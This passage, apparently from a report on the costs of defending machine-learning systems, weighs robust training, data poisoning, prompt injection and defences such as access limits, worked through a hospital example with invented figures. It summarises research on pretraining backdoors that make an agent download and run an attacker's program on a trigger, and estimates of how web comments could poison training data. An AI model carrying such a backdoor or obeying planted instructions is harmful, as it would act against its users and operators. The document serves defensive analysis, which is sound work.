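Suppose that a bank's model checks a million payments a year. An ordinary error costs $2, an attack error costs $20, and the robust version gives up three points of accuracy. With A and p as before, fewer successful attacks and more ordinary errors together save $124,600. If ordinary training costs $1,000 and robust training costs 100 times as much, the extra $99,000 leaves a net saving of $25,600. But if the bank retrains the model every quarter, the extra cost is $396,000 and the robust model loses money. (The paper does extend its equation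 to training costs, but prints a minus sign where its own result needs a plus. Its simplified equation without training costs also seems to have lost a z. The results it gives for r = 1 are right.)

The formula also assumes that attacks always fool the ordinary model. If they fool it with probability s, and the robust model with probability t, the break-even becomes:

z = rp(s − t) / (1 − p)

If r is 10 and attacks succeed 33% of the time against the ordinary model and 10% of the time against the robust one, the accuracy worth giving up falls from 8.7 points to 2.3. The formula also treats p as fixed, although some attackers would presumably stop trying once their attacks no longer worked.

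A model may not have to lose accuracy to become more robust. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of NIST slides, states that no system can have the highest possible accuracy and the highest possible robustness at once. A model could still do fairly well on both. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* tried about 2,200 set-ups for software that detects network intrusions. A small model that used 30 of the 123 available measurements classified 99.94% of ordinary traffic correctly. Under a severe attack, it was fooled less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for larger models with adversarial training.

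The paper partly credits gradient masking, in which the small model's design hides the gradients an attacker needs to calculate an attack. All the attacks in the experiment used gradients, so an attacker who works by guesswork might do better than they did. Still, a company should try a simpler model before it pays for a robust one.

### Raff's grid of attacks

To help companies decide which attacks deserve a robust model, Raff and colleagues sort them by type and by what the attacker knows:

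| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extraction | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model would be an important defence against them. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but other techniques defend against them well. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the victim is negligent. "Impractical" attacks need so much information that the attacker would have to spend an unreasonable amount to get it. These ratings are for an average company.

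One of their own cases is an exception to the last column. Cylance sold its antivirus product to home users, so anyone could take a copy apart and study it. Raff and colleagues call robust machine learning one of the only viable options in that case. The same reasoning applies to any model that a company installs on customers' devices or lets people download.

The table has no row for prompt injection. It most resembles black-box evasion, so it would count as "realistic", but the recommended remedy is unavailable because nobody sells a language model that reliably ignores planted instructions.

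### Is poisoning still unrealistic?

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using 250 documents, which is one reason to doubt the conclusion about poisoning. But the backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers thought it unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a far more dangerous backdoor. They trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. If a request mentioned a certain kind of file location, the agent might download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. It almost never did so without the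 trigger, and it scored as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tests, so a buyer could not detect the backdoor from those tests.

The rate for a single try could be much lower than 92.7%. An agent that issues the command on only 8% of tries has a 93% chance of issuing it at least once in 32 tries. That may be enough for an attacker, since an agent in use could encounter the trigger many times. The poisoned 0.1% also amounted to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as Souly's 250 documents, but some attacks still succeeded when the share was only 0.0005%.

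Both teams put their text straight into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an outsider could get it there by posting comments on web pages. They simulated the process and posted nothing. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When software extracted the text of those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

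3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 comments in the training data would therefore have to try posting on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Planting the 100 million tokens used in Hu's main experiment would take two million surviving comments and about 1.5 billion attempts, so nobody is likely to do it this way.

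Graf and colleagues also found that some poisoning fades. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, which shifted their largest model's preferences by 19 percentage points. Further training on clean conversations reduced the shift to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu found larger models easier to attack. One guess is that clean training may correct a general opinion more readily than a rule that applies only when a trigger appears.

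Someone may already be trying this for money. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large models. The claim is unconfirmed but worth following up.

A company that trains large models on text from the web can no longer dismiss data poisoning as unrealistic. Most other companies should still worry more about prompt injection, and a company that rents its model has to leave most of the prevention of poisoning to the provider. The hospital can protect its own monthly training by having staff approve the new data and keep the previous model in case they need to restore it.

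### Defences around the model

Most of the alternatives to a robust model leave the model as it is and change what surrounds it:

| Defence | Works best against | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed training data | Tampering with stored data | Data that was false when someone signed it | Looking after the keys |
| Differential privacy | Recovery of training data from the model | Theft of records that the system can open | Some accuracy |
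| Restricted access | Casual attackers and repeated attempts | Anyone with a genuine or stolen account | Inconvenience to users |
| Audits | Attacks that go on for months | One quick attack | Staff time |
| Human review | Errors that look wrong to an expert | Plausible errors and omissions | Staff time and delays |
| Limits on what the system can do | Large losses from any kind of attack | Harm within the limits | Less useful software |

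A digital signature is a code that software computes from a piece of data with a secret key. If someone later alters the data, the code no longer matches. Raff and colleagues suggest signing each training example together with its label. An attacker would then have to corrupt new examples before anyone signs them, or get hired as a labeller, and the owner could always return to older data that she trusts. At the hospital, signatures would expose an employee who edited the training file, but they wouldn't stop a patient who praises a fake cure, because his message is genuine and the hospital would sign it.

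Filtering out suspicious examples has a similar weakness. Vassilev warns that no filter can separate bad data from good where the two look alike.

Differential privacy gives an exact guarantee. For any result that the training might produce:

chance with a person's record ≤ e^ε × chance without it

The same limit applies the other way round. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value means more randomness and usually less accuracy. The guarantee also limits what an outsider can conclude. An employer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a job applicant took part in a medical study can't become more than 73% sure by studying a model trained with ε = 1, or more than 52.5% sure with ε = 0.1. If the "record" is a single message, though, a patient who sent 50 has much weaker protection than one who sent only one.

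Raff and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have all used the method. It would make the hospital's model less likely to reveal old messages, but it wouldn't stop a deceived assistant from opening a patient's file, which accounts for nearly all of the expected loss from stolen records.

Restricting access makes each attempt harder. A company can ask for a credit card before it lets someone use the model, or return "match" or "no match" instead of a detailed score. It can also retrain the model regularly, so that an attack prepared for the old version may fail on the new one. The hospital can't turn away patients who have no credit card, but it could give out accounts only at the reception desk. That would hinder a gang that wants 100 false accounts more than it would hinder a patient who wants to jump the queue.

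An audit of random results catches attackers and also puts an upper limit on p in the break-even formula. If r is 10, a clean sample of 600 messages means that a robust model could give up at most 4.5 points of accuracy and still break even. A clean sample of 6,000 lowers that limit to about half a point. At a minute per message and $60 an hour, the larger audit costs $6,000, but it might save the hospital from buying a robust model it doesn't need.

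Human review is the hardest of these defences to value. The radiologists trusted wrong suggestions, and Microsoft's testers bypassed approval steps, so there is reason to expect less from review than a job description implies. It probably works best when reviewers see few cases and look at the original material. One sign-off can also protect many users. Raff and colleagues point out that reviewing Tay's updates before release would have cost Microsoft little compared with the scandal.

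### Assuming that the model will be deceived

Limits on what a system can do reduce the damage from a successful attack, while the other defences try to prevent or notice one. Setting such limits is the main advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published in December 2025.

SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the instructions and the data separately, so that the database never treats an address as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, so David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He advises developers to treat the model as "inherently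 confusable".

Ordinary software should decide what the system may do, whatever the model outputs. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more access than the stranger has.

The rule can be hard to follow. If a patient forwards a letter from a clinic, the assistant is reading text by someone who has no right to see her record, so under a strict reading of the rule it couldn't open that record to answer her. The hospital might allow access to that one record and accept the risk, since a successful attack would expose one patient's record instead of 200,000.

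David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder but not impossible. He recommends logging what the model reads, writes and tries to do, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal the attack. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be unsuitable, so the comparison should include the option of not using one.

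### The hospital's purchases

The hospital has three offers. An access limit, enforced by the records database, would restrict the assistant to the record of the patient it is answering. It costs $60,000 a year and prevents 90% of the expected loss from stolen records, which saves $270,000. A filter that looks for planted instructions costs $150,000 and halves the losses from stolen records and false advice. The third offer is for a nurse to spend just over three and a half hours a day reading messages that the assistant has ranked low. This costs $80,000 and cuts the likelihood of a death from a low-ranked urgent message by 80%. All these figures are invented.

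Bought alone, the filter saves half of $345,000, or $172,500, so it seems to be worth its price. But once the access limit is in place, only $30,000 of the expected loss from stolen records remains, and the filter saves:

($30,000 + $45,000) / 2 = $37,500

The analyst therefore has to compare whole sets of purchases, not one product at a time. The last column shows the total if attacks on the queue become ten times as common:

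| Purchases | Cost of defences | Expected loss that remains | Total | Total with more attacks on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $441,000 | $441,000 | $675,000 |
| Access limit | $60,000 | $171,000 | $231,000 | $465,000 |
| Filter | $150,000 | $268,500 | $418,500 | $652,500 |
| Access limit and filter | $210,000 | $133,500 | $343,500 | $577,500 |
| Access limit and nurse review | $140,000 | $150,200 | $290,200 | $337,000 |

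At present the access limit alone is the cheapest choice. If a hospital bought the filter first and then the access limit, each purchase would pay for itself when it was made, but the hospital would end up $112,500 a year worse off than with the access limit alone.

The access limit would still be worth buying if the estimates had large errors, because it covers its cost by preventing only 20% of the loss from stolen records. The filter, bought alone, has to prevent 43% of the losses it covers to do the same, and attackers who reword their instructions could easily reduce its effectiveness below that.

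The nurse review saves only $20,800 for its $80,000. At the tenfold likelihood it saves $208,000, and the hospital should buy it. The two are equal when the expected number of deaths is about 0.0077 a year, nearly four times the current estimate:

$80,000 / (80% × $13 million) ≈ 0.0077

The board also has a limit of 0.005 expected deaths a year, and the current total is 0.0065. The access limit doesn't change that total. The review would reduce it to 0.0049, just under the board's limit. But the review would cost $80,000 to prevent 0.0016 expected deaths, or $50 million per death prevented, and another night nurse on a ward could probably save more lives for the money. The board should first look for something cheaper, such as having the nurse check only low-ranked messages from patients with heart disease. If it finds nothing, it has to either pay for the review or record that it is accepting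 a risk above its own limit.

The access limit does help meet the board's other requirement, that the yearly chance of a bill above $1 million be no more than one in 1,000. If it makes thefts of every size 90% rarer, the chance of losing the whole database falls from one in 200 to one in 2,000. This works only if the assistant's own keys give equally restricted access.

### Harm to other people and legal duties

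These sums count everyone's losses, but the hospital pays for only some of them. Of the $3 million loss from one theft of records, $760,000 falls on the hospital and $2.24 million on patients. At one theft every ten years, the access limit saves the hospital $68,400 a year, slightly more than it costs. If the price were $70,000, a finance director who counted only the hospital's losses would reject a defence that saves $270,000 a year in all.

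Apart from any compensation or legal costs, the nurse review saves the hospital almost nothing, even at the tenfold likelihood, because the harm it prevents is the deaths of patients. The analyst should show the board both the hospital's own total and the total for everyone. The gap between the two is even larger for a company whose chatbot misinforms voters, or whose model other firms build into their products, and such a company has fewer reasons of its own to close it.

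The law can narrow that gap by making the organisation pay for harm to others, or by requiring certain precautions whatever they save. The analyst should include required precautions in every set of purchases and then look for the cheapest set. But some duties leave room for judgement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk and lets organisations take costs into account, so a written calculation may help the hospital show why it chose one measure over another. Raff and colleagues find that current law doesn't clearly settle who is liable for an attack on a model. This makes compensation hard to predict, so the analyst should estimate it as a range.

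### When to recalculate

The hospital should write down what would change each decision. The filter becomes worth buying if its price falls below $37,500. The review becomes worth buying if attacks on the queue rise from one every ten years to about two every five years. A single online post with working instructions could signal such a rise, so it should be enough for the hospital to reconsider the review. The hospital should also make new estimates before it gives the assistant any new power.

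Raff and colleagues say the organisations that should expect to need robust models soonest are governments, banks, and companies whose models other firms build on. They advise everyone else to include robustness in their long-term plans.

Defences also change the ranking. With the access limit in place, the expected loss from stolen records falls to $30,000, the same as for outages. False advice now ranks first at $45,000 and prescription fraud second at $40,000. The hospital has not yet asked for a price on a defence against fraud, and it should pay no more than $40,000 a year for one, however well it works.
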